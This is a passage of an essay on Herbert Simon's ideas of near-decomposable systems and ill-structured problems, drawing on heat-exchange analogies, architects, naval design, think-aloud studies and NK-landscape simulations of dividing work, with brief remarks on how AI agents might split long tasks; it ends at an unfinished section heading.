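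Suppose someone in room A needs to know room B's average temperature to within half a degree, and relies on the last reading she received. Room B starts at 11 degrees and drifts towards 18. If heat passes through the wall at rate w, room B's average rises by 7(1 − e^(−2wt)) degrees in t hours. Setting this equal to half a degree gives the time at which she needs a new reading.

| Rate through the wall, per hour | Time until the first reading is half a degree out |
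|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37 hours |
| 0.01 | 3.7 hours |
| 0.025 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.1 | 22 minutes |

The time that people in the two rooms can go between exchanges of readings shrinks in proportion as the coupling grows. Inside each room, a ten-degree difference between cubicles takes 1.5 hours to shrink to half a degree, regardless of the wall. The two times are equal when the wall lets heat through at about a fortieth of the rate inside the rooms. With any stronger coupling, people have to exchange readings before either room has settled. A single average for a room is then a poor summary, because it may matter which cubicles are next to the wall.

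The interval also lengthens as the work goes on. If she asks for a new reading each time the old one is half a degree out, she needs thirteen over about five and a half days. The first comes after 3.7 hours and the last after a wait of 35 hours, after which the remaining drift is smaller than her tolerance. By analogy, two departments should talk often at the beginning of a project, when their assumptions are far apart, and less often later. Someone who knew the rate through the wall could calculate the drift from the start instead of taking readings. Departments can rarely do this, since nobody has an equation for how another team's design will change.

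Coupling can also be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Fisher and Ando's second theorem covers this case, and one of their examples is a series of arms races in which the weapons stocks in one race may influence the next race with little influence back. In the building firm, the accountants depend heavily on the drawings, but the draughtsmen can work for weeks without hearing from the accountants. Despite this strong link, the firm can divide the work safely if the draughtsmen go first.

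The same reasoning applies to a long task that several AI agents share, or that one agent works on over many sessions, when only summaries pass between agents or sessions. Each piece of work should be long enough for the decisions inside it to settle and short enough that the rest of the task doesn't change much in the meantime. A wide range of lengths meets both conditions when the pieces are weakly coupled, but no length does when they are strongly coupled. In that case, cutting the work into shorter pieces only means that people or agents pass on summaries of work that is still changing.

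### Where work differs from heat

This rule extends the theorem by analogy, since the theorem itself covers only linear systems with fixed coefficients. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, so a weak link carries only a small effect at first. Fisher and Ando wrote that the theorems were strictly known to hold only for linear relations, though Fisher had since extended the main results to one important class of nonlinear systems. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that the idea holds more widely. They simulated the nonlinear equations of a standard test model of an electricity grid, made of three copies of a smaller grid with a few extra connections. Replacing one copy with a single variable left the rest of the model behaving almost as before, but doing the same with an arbitrarily chosen group of points gave badly wrong results. However, their method found the groups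 by treating the equations as linear, which is accurate only while the grid stays close to its normal synchronised state.

Many design decisions have no such normal state to stay close to. Suppose the building firm can buy only a 12-kilowatt or a 20-kilowatt boiler. The drawing office can make the walls slightly thinner several times without affecting the heating engineers. Then one more small change takes the heat loss past 12 kilowatts. The house now needs the larger boiler, which doesn't fit the boiler room, so the drawing office has to move a wall. The link between the departments looked negligible until both had to redo their work. Discrete choices that depend on each other in this way also make good solutions harder to find, which is a separate problem from how often people should talk.

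The walls in Simon's building stay fixed, but people at work often make decisions that change the coupling between departments. If the heating engineers decide to send warm air through hollow floors, every later change to the floor plan also changes the heating. A manager who found in March that the two departments could work apart for a month can't assume the same in June. The firm can also weaken a link on purpose, for example by fixing the size of the boiler room in advance as part of an interface between the departments.

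Averages also summarize heat better than they summarize work. An unusually hot cubicle loses its excess heat to its neighbour within an hour or two, and after that only the room's total heat matters. Mistakes and odd details in a design don't fade like this. The heating department may truthfully report that its design is finished, within budget and within the agreed heat loss, even though one of its pipes runs through a beam that holds up the roof. This summary leaves out the pipe's route, which is what the drawing office needed to know.

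Simon met a form of this objection in biology. The physicist Walter Elsasser had argued that the fine structure of molecules in an organism can't be averaged out, because over time it affects the cell's behaviour at every level. Simon thought Elsasser had overlooked how much hierarchy simplifies the description of an organism. He replied that the details that control an organism's slow development can be separated from those that control the fast chemistry of its cells. On this view, some small details do matter in the long run, and we have to be able to tell which ones. Biologists can find out by studying the same kind of organism thousands of times, but an engineer summarizing a new design has to guess which details will matter to people whose work she hasn't seen.

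## Ill-structured problems and how they are worked piece by piece

An engineer who starts on a new design rarely gets a complete statement of the problem. In his 1973 paper, Simon remarked that researchers defined such ill-structured problems only by what they lacked, much as people call an object in the sky a UFO when they can't explain it. He wanted to know whether these problems were really beyond the problem-solving programs of his day, and he began with well-structured problems.

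### What a well-structured problem needs

For Simon, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could carry it out.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal, and every state it might reach or consider in at least one problem space.
3. The solver can represent the moves between states, including moves that break the rules but are worth thinking about.
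4. The solver can represent in some problem space anything it could learn about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon's General Problem Solver needed much the same things before it could start, but a problem can suit the program without being well structured. Simon examined two of the tidiest activities he could find, proving theorems in formal logic and playing chess, and neither met all six conditions.

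Theorem proving meets the first requirement, because a mechanical checker can confirm a finished proof. The fourth is harder to meet, because someone looking for a proof may reason about the logical system from outside, imitate the proof of a similar theorem, or work with a table instead of formulas. Some definitions of a well-structured problem require the solver to list all such resources in advance, which makes a problem ill-structured if she solves it with an idea that occurs to her halfway through.

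A familiar puzzle shows how much such an idea can help. A chessboard is missing two opposite corners, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A solver who thinks only about the positions of dominoes faces an enormous search, but one who considers the squares' colours, which the rules don't mention, finishes in a minute. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no arrangement can work. In Simon's view, ingenuity generally requires leaving the original problem space in this way.

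Chess does not fully meet the first and fifth conditions. In principle every position has a best move, but no player can compute it. A chess program instead estimates how good the resulting positions are and picks the move that scores highest, which may still lose the game. The scores are also predictions of what will happen on a real board, where the opponent's reply brings new information and the player can't take the last move back. Choosing one move is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game means redefining the problem repeatedly.

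A solver with unlimited computing power would have no such trouble, since it could follow every line of play to the end. In checkers, more computing power settled a question that had been out of practical reach, even though the rules had not changed. In 2007 researchers completed a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Simon concluded that structure is relative to the solver. In his view, problems in the world are mostly ill structured, and they become well structured while somebody prepares them for a solver. One could object that this preparation is the real problem solving and that programs only do what is left over. Simon replied, as he had earlier with Newell, that if this were right, a person given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, because the preparation would already be done for the rest. But he conceded that much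 of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

### How the problem changes during the work

Simon's system for ill-structured problems has two main parts. The first is a solver like the General Problem Solver, which works on what he called the immediate problem space. This space holds the goals, constraints, specifications and ways of generating alternatives currently in use. The second is a "noticing and evoking mechanism".

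The solver and the noticing mechanism take turns. The solver changes a drawing, for example, or adds a figure to a page. The noticing mechanism recognises a feature of the new situation and retrieves what is associated with it from long-term memory, perhaps a constraint, a subgoal or another kind of design to try. It adds this to the immediate problem space or substitutes it for something already there, and it can interrupt the solver to do so. The solver then continues with a slightly different problem. Information from outside changes the problem in the same way. A robot that finds an obstacle missing from its internal map revises the map and faces a new problem, which is again well defined for the moment.

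Simon sketched a chess program along these lines. Its memory holds a large set of rules, each pairing a pattern on the board with a move worth considering. A given position triggers only a few rules, and those make up the program's problem for that turn. After the opponent replies, the new position triggers different rules.

Simon tied this organisation to a serial processor with a very large memory. Such a processor takes in and puts out a few items at a time. Almost everything in its memory is irrelevant at any given moment, but any item might become relevant later, so the problem it is working on has to keep changing. Simon considered the alternative of gathering all the relevant information at the start, and asked, "bringing it together where?" The processor would still have to find the item it needed at each step, and its attention would still appear to shift from one part of the problem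 to another.

Simon argued that any problem will appear ill-structured to a serial machine that can draw on a very large memory or a large outside world. He suggested that well-structured and ill-structured problems might differ only in the size of the knowledge base. If so, programs could take on ill-structured problems without any new kind of mechanism. He and his colleagues later tried out this idea on scientific discovery with a program called BACON.

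### An architect sizes a boiler

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house without taking a standard design off the shelf. The client says something about the size of the family and names a budget, which the architect may not treat as a firm limit. There is no definite test of success. Nobody could list all the houses the architect might consider, since the list would have to include geodesic domes and houses made of ice or camel hide. Nobody can predict exactly how the finished building will behave, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

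The architect can still start, because the task itself brings relevant knowledge to mind. He knows that he has to settle early on the type of frame and the number of storeys, and he has a rough order of work. The house divides into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure divides into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities such as heating. Simon took this account from Walter Reitman's study of a composer writing a fugue. The composer started with little more than the requirement that the piece be a fugue, and nearly all the other constraints arose as he worked.

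When the architect reaches the heating, his memory or a handbook supplies the requirements. Simon's are that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 degrees outside. He leaves the rate at which the walls lose heat as a letter, k. Suppose it is 0.1 BTU per hour for each square foot of wall and each degree of difference. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree.) If the house has 3,000 square feet of wall, and one ignores the roof and floor, the loss is

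3,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 22,500 BTU per hour,

or about 6.6 kilowatts. The building firm that can buy only a 12-kilowatt or a 20-kilowatt boiler would choose the smaller one. This subproblem had a definite test and a known method, and it took a few minutes.

Some weeks later, while working on the living room, the architect decides to replace 600 square feet of wall with glass so that the family can see the garden. Glass loses heat ten times as fast as the wall, at 1.0 BTU. The remaining wall now loses 18,000 BTU per hour and the glass 45,000, for a total of 63,000, or about 18.5 kilowatts. The earlier answer no longer holds, and the house needs the larger boiler. The smaller boiler would still have been enough with less than about 270 square feet of glass.

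Thinking about a view of the garden does not bring the boiler to mind, so the architect will go back to the heating only if the large area of glass makes him think of heat loss. An experienced architect will probably make the connection, but a beginner may not. Simon expected such lapses in any design of this complexity. The architect tests the finished design against the requirements that come to mind at the time, so the house may pass even though it violates a requirement it satisfied two months earlier. Other requirements may never come to mind.

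According to Simon, training reduces this danger. Architects learn to divide the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible, and to make some general decisions early that constrain all the parts. The order of the work then provides much of the coordination, but it also shapes the result. An architect who designs the front of the house before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms.

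### Fourteen departments design a battleship

Organisations work through large designs in a similar way. Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British Navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his staff first stated in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction drew up provisional schemes with estimates of size and cost, and the Sea Lords chose among them. The naval constructors then drew the approximate shape of the ship, and the departments for engines and guns settled where the propellers, funnels, magazines and guns would go. The specialists in torpedoes and electricity joined in only after these three main departments had reached an understanding. Those responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation joined later still.

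Some fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Murray wrote that the hardest stage came near the end, when requirements generally turned out to overlap and the ship could not have the best of everything. The departments then met to agree on the least harmful compromises.

Each group of experts had a fairly well-structured task, though the more complex tasks had to be divided further first. The process as a whole met none of the six conditions. Simon described the architect's problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large", and this also fits the Navy's problem.

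The Navy guarded against forgotten requirements more carefully than the architect did. In an architect's office, one person has to remember nearly everything, but the Navy spread that work among its departments, so the director of torpedoes, for example, was unlikely to forget the requirements for torpedoes. Giving each requirement an advocate takes many meetings, and it brings into the open some conflicts that would otherwise have been overlooked. A requirement that belongs to no department can still be forgotten.

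The two examples provide little evidence of how designers think, because neither Simon nor Murray recorded what a designer does from one minute to the next. Simon imagined his architect, and Murray described at a high level how the departments worked with one another.

### Designers thinking aloud

Pirolli (1992), *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, contains such records. It is the final report of a project that Pirolli carried out with Vinod Goel. They asked experts in architecture, mechanical engineering and the design of training courses to think aloud while working on a realistic task for about two hours, and analysed three of the sessions in detail. In one, an architect designed an automated post office for a university campus. For comparison, they used published transcripts of students solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which the solver has to find which digit each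 letter stands for.

About a quarter of the designers' statements about the design went towards working out what the problem was, compared with 0.3 per cent for the puzzle solvers. The designers did most of this at the beginning but came back to it later. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, adds that strict deduction produced 41 per cent of the statements in the letter puzzles but only 1.3 per cent in the design sessions. The designers also built on earlier ideas and rarely threw them away, whereas a puzzle solver who follows a wrong path usually learns only that it is wrong.

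Goel attributes much of this to the kind of constraint involved. A puzzle's rules define it, so a solver who breaks them is no longer solving that puzzle, whereas a client's wishes can be negotiated. The post office architect, looking down on the small triangular site, told the experimenter that with a real client he would go back and propose redesigning the whole space between the buildings. Goel concluded that ill-structured and well-structured problems differ substantively, which Simon had denied.

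Simon could reply that the study compares prepared problems with unprepared ones. Newell and Simon had structured the puzzles before the students saw them, leaving the students almost nothing to structure. The designers received a brief of a page or so and had to do the rest themselves, as his theory would predict. Some of the gap may also come from comparing experts on long tasks with students on short ones. The study deliberately contrasted extreme cases, and Pirolli places some mathematical problems in between. Goel grants that the two kinds of problem solving are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, and that the differences emerge only in a more abstract description. Simon's claim was about the basic processes, so this evidence doesn't weaken it much. It counts more against his suggestion that the two kinds of problem may differ only in the size of the knowledge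 base, because knowing more doesn't make a fixed rule negotiable.

Reed (2015) reached a similar position in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, a review of more than forty years of research. He compared how people represent puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems, recall knowledge of similar problems, and search for solutions. He found that the same information-processing principles apply to all of these problems, but apply differently as problems become less well structured. This mostly supports Simon, though principles broad enough to cover every problem are also compatible with most of what Goel observed.

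The same sessions provide a rare measurement of how a real design divides into parts. The architect worked on 34 components of the post office, such as the roof, the lighting and the mail storage. Pirolli counted a link whenever the architect brought up one component while working on another, and found 7.4 per cent of the 1,122 possible links. The figure for the letter puzzle was 20 per cent. These percentages are a weak basis for comparison because the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. The architect made about 83 links, or 2.4 per component, while the puzzle solver made six links among six columns, or one per column.

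Near-decomposability depends on whether the links cluster. The 34 components fell into four groups, and the printed report gives a link density of 13.4 per cent between groups and 4.5 per cent inside them. These figures contradict the report's conclusion that the design was nearly decomposable, and they seem to be reversed. The groups had 9, 18, 4 and 3 components, so 396 of the possible links lay inside groups and 726 between them. The printed percentages imply about 115 links in all, but reversing them gives about 86, close to the actual count. Links were therefore probably about three times as dense inside groups as between them.

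The study covers one architect over two hours and counts only the links he noticed. If he had chosen the glass without thinking of the heating, and sized the boiler without thinking of the glass, the study would have recorded no link between the glass and the heating. A low count can mean either that the parts hardly affect one another or that the designer has overlooked how they do.

### Critics who doubt that there is a problem to solve

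Some design theorists object that Simon writes as if the designer had a definite problem to solve. Dorst (2006) argues in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* that the problem can't be known at any fixed point in the work. In a study with Nigel Cross, he found that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together until the two match, rather than settling the problem first. Each interpretation of the problem also rests on earlier ones, so two designers who start from the same brief may end up working on quite different problems.

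Dorst borrows an example from Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends who want to see a good film on Saturday night have to choose from what is on, which is problem solving. If they decide to have a party instead, they have to work out what sort of party it will be, how to learn what they need to know, and how they will make decisions together. Hatchuel regards planning the party as design, which includes problem solving but goes beyond it.

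Simon could accept most of this. He said that the architect's problem keeps changing, and Simon's system never needs a complete statement of it. A party, like a house, would begin with a few constraints and acquire more as people thought of food, music and neighbours. The solver needs only a definite problem for the next few minutes. In *The Problem of Design Problems*, Dorst himself proposes studying the local problems that designers face in a given situation and setting aside the overall problem as an abstraction.

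Dorst's charge of circularity is harder to answer. Simon says that an ill-structured subproblem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one as the architect remembers relevant facts. Dorst replies that nothing in the example supports this, and that Simon is restating his assumption that only well-structured problems can be solved. The conversion is the difficult part, and Simon assigned it to a noticing mechanism that he didn't specify. In 1973 he could point to a program, written with John Hayes, that read the instructions for fairly simple puzzles and turned them into a form the General Problem Solver could use. Designing a house is a much harder problem. Simon also saw a bias in the process that Dorst might have used against him. A solver fits new information into categories it already has, which tends to preserve its existing view of the problem, so it may fail to notice the facts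 that ought to change that view.

The planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber raised a different difficulty, about problems where people disagree over the goal. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls such problems "wicked" and contrasts them with "tame" ones, such as those in mathematics and chess. In the same year, Simon argued that even problems in mathematics and chess are ill-structured. Rittel and Webber wrote that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. They also wrote that policies on social problems can't be correct or false, and that it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions without severe qualifications.

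Simon had never required an optimal solution, and he could fairly add that planners do reach decisions, often by meeting and agreeing on a compromise, as the Navy's departments did. But a town arguing over where to put a motorway lacks a test for proposed routes because its residents want different things. Planners with perfect memory and more computing power would face the same dispute. A program can supply the missing test for some problems, but here people would first have to agree on what it should measure.

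### Short pieces inside a long project

If Simon is right, the work at any moment in a long project can be short and well defined, but throughout the project somebody has to choose which subproblem to take up next, and somebody has to remember which earlier requirements still hold.

Pirolli traced the six times that the architect of the post office considered the outdoor seating. At first he meant to keep the seats under the evergreens, and the second time he confirmed that he would leave the existing ones alone. The third time he made the seating part of the building, and the fourth time he separated the two again. He then moved the seats to the edges of the site, and finally staggered them to break up the symmetry without blocking people's way. He considered the seating only briefly each time. But if he had given it to a colleague as a separate job at the start, the colleague would have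 kept the seats under the trees and reported the job finished. To get the final arrangement, the architect would have had to send the job back repeatedly, explaining each time what had changed elsewhere.

AI systems trained only on short tasks would get plenty of practice at pieces like sizing the boiler. Whether they would learn to choose the next piece well depends on how their trainers define the tasks. Deciding that the windows should come before the heating takes only a moment, but the consequences may not appear for months. Trainers who want to score that choice immediately need an overseer who can judge whether it is sensible, as Farquhar and co-authors propose.

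The work of remembering requirements can also be divided into short jobs. After each change, someone can check the design against a written list of requirements. In a design with 34 components, changing one calls for 33 checks on the others, which a person would find tedious but a machine could do easily. The list guards against forgetting a known requirement, such as the boiler, but it won't reveal one that nobody has thought of or show that an old one no longer matters because the client now wants something else.

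### A solver that sees more at once

Simon based his argument on a processor that handles a few items at a time, but a current language model can draw on all the text in its context window at each step. In some models, that window has room for several books. The context window might now be the answer to Simon's question about where to bring all the information together.

This removes one cause of the architect's mistake. If the heating calculation and the living room plans are both in the context window, the model has the boiler's capacity available when it chooses the glass. But Simon's other point still applies, because the model must also recognise that the glass affects the heating calculation. If it attends only to the view, it will make the same error as the beginner. Simon's argument doesn't settle how reliably models make such connections across a long text, which would have to be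 tested by experiment.

A larger context window can't supply information that comes from outside only after somebody has acted, such as the client's reaction to the drawings, the leak in the roof or the opponent's next move. A project lasting months can also produce more text than any window holds.

A larger context window increases the size of problem that counts as "small". A solver that can hold the heating, the walls and the windows in context together can treat them as one subproblem, without guessing where to divide them. Closely connected work that a person would have to divide might then need no division, which would reduce the errors caused by dividing it badly. One system working on the whole group would also have an advantage over several systems that each work on only one part.

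That advantage doesn't by itself favour training on long tasks, because a developer can show a system the complete record of a project and still reward it only for the next hour's work. Recalculating the boiler size after seeing the new windows is a short task even if the record runs to a thousand pages. A system trained on whole projects might have learned from how earlier ones ended which details in such a record tend to cause trouble later. If so, it would still do better, mainly at the work Simon left to the noticing mechanism.

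## Searching part by part and the cost of a wrong split

Two departments can each make the best decision open to them and still leave their firm with a worse house than it could have built. Suppose a building firm's engineers choose between a boiler and a heat pump, and its draughtsmen choose between thin walls and thick ones. A heat pump works well only in a house that loses little heat, and thick walls cost more than they save in a house with a boiler. A boiler with thin walls makes a decent house, a heat pump with thick walls makes a better one, and the other two combinations are worse than both. If the firm's standard house has a boiler and thin walls, each department is right to reject the alternative. The firm won't build the better house unless somebody changes the heating and the walls together.

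Design decisions can lead to different final designs depending on where they start, whereas the rooms in Simon's building reach the same average temperature whatever order they exchange heat in.

Economists and management scholars study this problem with NK landscapes, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to model evolution. A design consists of N choices, each with two options, written 0 and 1. Each choice's contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices, and the design's value is the average of the N contributions. In Kauffman's version, the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1. The landscape is like a map on which each place is a design, its height is the design's value, and neighbouring places differ in one choice. A local peak is a design that no single change improves.

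If K is 0, the landscape has one peak, and anyone who keeps making improvements will reach it. If K is at its maximum, every change redraws every contribution, so a design's value doesn't help predict its neighbours' values. With 12 choices, each design then has a 1 in 13 chance of being better than all 12 of its neighbours, so about 315 of the 4,096 designs are peaks.

In a search by modules, each worker changes only their own group of choices and keeps a change if the result improves. Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999) point out in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation* that the number of peaks therefore depends on how the choices are divided among the searchers as well as on the landscape. The boiler with thin walls is a peak when separate departments control the heating and the walls, but not when one designer controls both.

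### Twelve choices in six pairs

A small example shows the effects of dividing the work differently. A design has twelve choices in six pairs, and the two choices in each pair depend on each other, like the heating and the walls. A pair is worth 0.6 at 00, 0.2 at 01 or 10, and 1.0 at 11, and the design's value is the average over the pairs. The starting design is random. The workers take turns, and each tests every combination of settings for the choices he controls and keeps the best.

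| Choices per worker | Workers | Trials in total | Average final value | Chance of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 0.80 | 1 in 64 |
| 2, matching the pairs | 6 | 24 | 1.00 | certain |
| 2, cutting across the pairs | 6 | 24 | 0.80 | 1 in 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 0.93 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 | 1.00 | certain |
| 6 | 2 | 128 | 1.00 | certain |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 1.00 | certain |

With one worker per choice, a pair that starts at 00 or 11 stays there, because either worker would make things worse by moving alone. If a pair starts at 01 or 10, the worker who moves first decides the outcome. If his choice is at 0, he changes it to 1 and the pair ends at 11, with a value of 1.0. If it is at 1, he changes it to 0 and the pair ends at 00, with a value of 0.6. On average, half the pairs end at 11, and all six do so once in 64 attempts.

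Six workers who each control a true pair always find the best design, with no more trials than the twelve workers need. Six workers whose groups cut across the pairs do as badly as the twelve, because each controls one part from each of two different pairs. Groups of three need more trials than matched pairs. They also do worse, because their boundaries split two of the six pairs. So one can tell little about the quality of a division from the number of groups without knowing where the boundaries fall.

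The workers in this example take turns. If both members of a pair at 01 acted at the same moment, each would see that changing alone would help, both would change, and the pair would land on 10. The same thing could then happen at 10, and the pair could switch back and forth forever.

### Scattered links and clustered links

Each choice in the six pairs depends on only one other, so K is 1. But a low K doesn't guarantee that a problem divides well. Marengo and Dosi (2003), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, wrote a procedure to find the finest division that still lets step-by-step improvement reach the best design from any starting point. They ran it on random NK landscapes with 12 choices. Even at very small values of K, the largest group in the division contained all or nearly all of the 12 choices.

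Random links between choices don't cluster. Even when each choice depends on only one other, a few chains like choice 1 depending on choice 5, choice 5 on choice 9 and choice 9 on choice 2 tie the whole design together. This supports Simon's view that near-decomposability is a strong property.

The requirement becomes much easier to meet if the firm will accept a good design instead of the best one. Marengo and Dosi generated 100 random problems of 12 choices, none of which they could divide without risk of missing the best design. When they accepted any design in the top few per cent, they could divide the problems much more finely. Removing a choice from the largest group roughly halves the search time. Frenken and colleagues found the same pattern when they accepted any design within a set percentage of the best.

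The parts do not have to be fully independent either. In an example of Marengo and Dosi's with three choices, the best design is 100 and the second best is 010, which no single change improves. If each choice has its own worker, they can therefore end at 010 from every starting point except 100. If one worker takes the first two choices and another takes the third, they always reach 100, although the right setting for the third choice depends on the other two. Starting from 001, the first worker moves to 011, the best he can do until the third choice changes. The second worker then moves to 010, which lets the first worker reach 100. The division works only because the first worker revises choices he had already made, as Pirolli's architect kept returning to the seats outside the post office.

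### Fast at first, then stuck

Fine divisions have an advantage early in a search. Marengo and Dosi compared two searches on a problem with 12 choices that can't be divided without loss. One changed a single choice at a time, and the other could change any number at once. The one-at-a-time search climbed quickly and stayed ahead throughout the first 180 steps. It then got stuck at a local peak, while the other kept climbing slowly and reached the best design after more than 3,000 steps.

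Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, repeated the comparison with 40 choices that divide perfectly into groups of five. They ran 100 searchers who changed one choice at a time, 100 who searched in the correct groups of five, and 100 who searched in groups of ten. After 10,000 steps, every searcher with the correct groups had found the best of about a trillion designs, and none of the others had. The one-at-a-time searchers were well ahead in the first few hundred steps but got stuck on various lower peaks. Those with groups of ten were still improving slowly at the end.

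Brusoni and colleagues also made searchers compete by removing the 20 worst every 50 steps and replacing them with new ones that copied the methods of the best. The one-at-a-time method took over the population before the correct groups of five could produce better results. Frenken and colleagues had run a similar contest with 180 searchers of six kinds, who divided 12 choices into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. When the problem could be divided perfectly, the searchers with the matching groups tended to win. When it couldn't be divided at all, the searchers who considered all 12 choices together lost to simpler methods, even though only they were certain to find the best design eventually.

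Their most interesting case is a nearly decomposable landscape with three groups of four tightly linked choices, where one choice in each group also affects the next group. Because of these few links, any division of the problem risks missing the best design. Searchers who divided the choices into groups of four still beat those who treated the problem as a whole. So did searchers who used groups of three, even though this wrongly separated tightly linked choices. So Simon's claim that people must divide problems that are not fully divisible, and usually gain by it, holds in this model if speed matters enough.

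The modeller decides how much speed counts, though. These contests remove the losers every 10 or 50 steps, while a search of the whole problem may need thousands of steps to catch up. Longer intervals would give the slower methods more time to do so. A developer who compares two ways of dividing work among AI agents can make the same mistake by stopping the comparison early, because the finer division is likely to look best while easy improvements remain.

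### When conditions keep changing

Brusoni and colleagues argue that rapid change favours less modular designs, although many writers recommend modularity for uncertain times because a firm can replace one module and leave the rest alone. In Brusoni and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 independent choices, each step puts the searchers in a new random position. Searchers who could change any number of choices at once gained far more from a bad position than those who changed one at a time. Marengo and Dosi similarly report that as the values of designs changed more often, firms with coarser divisions of the problem took over, even when it was fully decomposable.

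This result assumes that every searcher tries one change per step, however many modules it has, which is hard to defend for a firm with many workers. If 1,000 choices are independent, 1,000 workers can each test the other setting of their own choice at the same time and keep the better one, so they have the best design after one round. Each worker needs to see the effect of their own change, but that is much easier when the choices are unlinked. The simulations therefore show that making one small change at a time is a poor response to upheaval, but they don't show that dividing the work is.

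The industrial cases that Brusoni and colleagues describe point to an arrangement the simulations leave out, in which a firm divides the work and also pays some people to understand how the parts fit together. Rolls-Royce split the compression work in its RB211 aircraft engine across three shafts instead of the usual two, which made the engine more modular. It raised the thrust of this design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds, while its two main competitors had to develop new engine families. In the hard-disk industry, a new kind of magnetic head upset the established division of the product into components. Fujitsu bought components from outside suppliers, as its rivals did, but it had kept investing in knowledge of the whole disk drive and managed the change well. These are a few cases chosen to illustrate an argument.

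### Finding the right split

Everything so far takes the division as given, but the firm must also find a good one. Marengo and Dosi argue that computing the best division is harder than solving the problem itself. Their procedure for finding it starts from a list of all the designs in order of value and checks which divisions lead to the best design from every other design. Anyone who has that list already knows the best design and doesn't need a division. Marengo and Dosi take this point from Simon, who held that only someone with perfect knowledge of a problem could divide it perfectly.

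For many problems, however, a designer can learn how the choices interact without ranking every design. In the six-pair example, she can start from any design and record its value. She then changes each choice alone, which takes 12 trials, and each possible pair of choices together, which takes 66. If the effect of changing two choices together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the two choices are coupled. After these 79 trials she knows the six pairs, and 24 more give her the best design, for a total of 103 trials, compared with 4,096 to test every design. Finding the division takes more than three times as many trials as using it. With 100 choices, the same test for coupling takes 5,051 trials, while there are more than 10^30 possible designs.

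The test works so well because each coupling in the example shows up whatever the other choices are, but real couplings may be hidden by those choices. A designer who tested the windows and the boiler in a house with small windows would record them as independent. If two choices interact only when five others have one particular combination of settings, the interaction shows up in only one of the 32 possible combinations.

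Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, asked how well managers with limited knowledge could find the right departments by trial and error. They gave each simulated problem a true structure, such as five groups of six choices, and created 100 firms that began with random departments. The firms could split a department, merge two, or move a choice from one to another, but they compared only two departments at a time and noticed only which choices seemed to affect which. Ethiraj and Levinthal tried four kinds of structure, in which the links between groups were either weak or strong and ran either one way, from earlier groups to later ones, or both ways. They call the one-way structures hierarchical, a narrower use of the word than Simon's.

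The direction of the links mattered more than their strength. When the links ran one way, all the firms settled on the true departments, even if the links between departments were strong. With weak links in both directions, most firms found the true structure, but about six arrangements survived. With strong links in both directions, the firms never found it. A choice that belonged equally well in two departments moved back and forth between them, and nobody in the model had enough information to stop this.

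Reorganising can help a firm even when managers do it imperfectly. Ethiraj and Levinthal let departments improve their own choices, and compared firms that reorganised at the same time with firms that kept their random departments. With weak links, the firms that reorganised ended at an average value of about 0.68, while those that didn't had reached 0.61 after 100 periods. With strong two-way links, reorganising still helped, although firms never found the true departments. Firms that kept random departments gained almost nothing from local improvements. Reorganising stopped helping when conditions changed faster than firms could adjust. With 60 choices and a one in four chance of upheaval in each period, firms that reorganised survived no better than firms that didn't, and their results varied twice as much.

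This result is more hopeful than Marengo and Dosi's, partly because the firms only have to find out which choices interact, and do not have to be certain of reaching the best design from every starting point. The model also builds in a tidy structure of equal groups. Ethiraj and Levinthal note that Schaefer showed in 1999 that finding the right modules in a structure of arbitrary form is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases. A simulation of this kind cannot show whether a real problem resembles the tidy structures or the worst cases.

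### When the belief is wrong

A firm can divide its labour differently from how it believes its problem divides. Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo (2002), in *The Uneasy Organizational Matching Between Distribution of Knowledge, Division of Labor*, modelled the two separately. In their model, managers set a target design and revise it one group of choices at a time, grouping the choices they believe belong together. Workers then try to match the target, each within their own group of choices, and managers learn how good a target was only from what the workers produce.

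When managers correctly believed that the 15 choices fell into three groups of five, the finest possible division of labour worked best, because workers carried out each target quickly and accurately and the managers could judge it fairly. When the managers believed the groups were smaller than they really were, the same efficient workforce locked the firm into a poor design. Workers in larger groups were slower and less exact, and because they often missed the target, the managers were less likely to settle on a bad one. But with no division of labour at all, the workforce was too slow for the managers to learn anything.

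Dosi and colleagues also studied choices that belong to two groups. They arranged 16 choices in four groups of five, with two choices shared between the first and second groups and two between the third and fourth. Dividing the 16 into four groups of four did worse than either alternative they tried. Two groups of eight, which kept all the interacting choices together, reached the best design slowly. The fastest division put each shared pair in only one group, leaving the neighbouring group with its own three choices. Once the shared choices were right, those three could be set to fit them.

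### Too many pieces or too few

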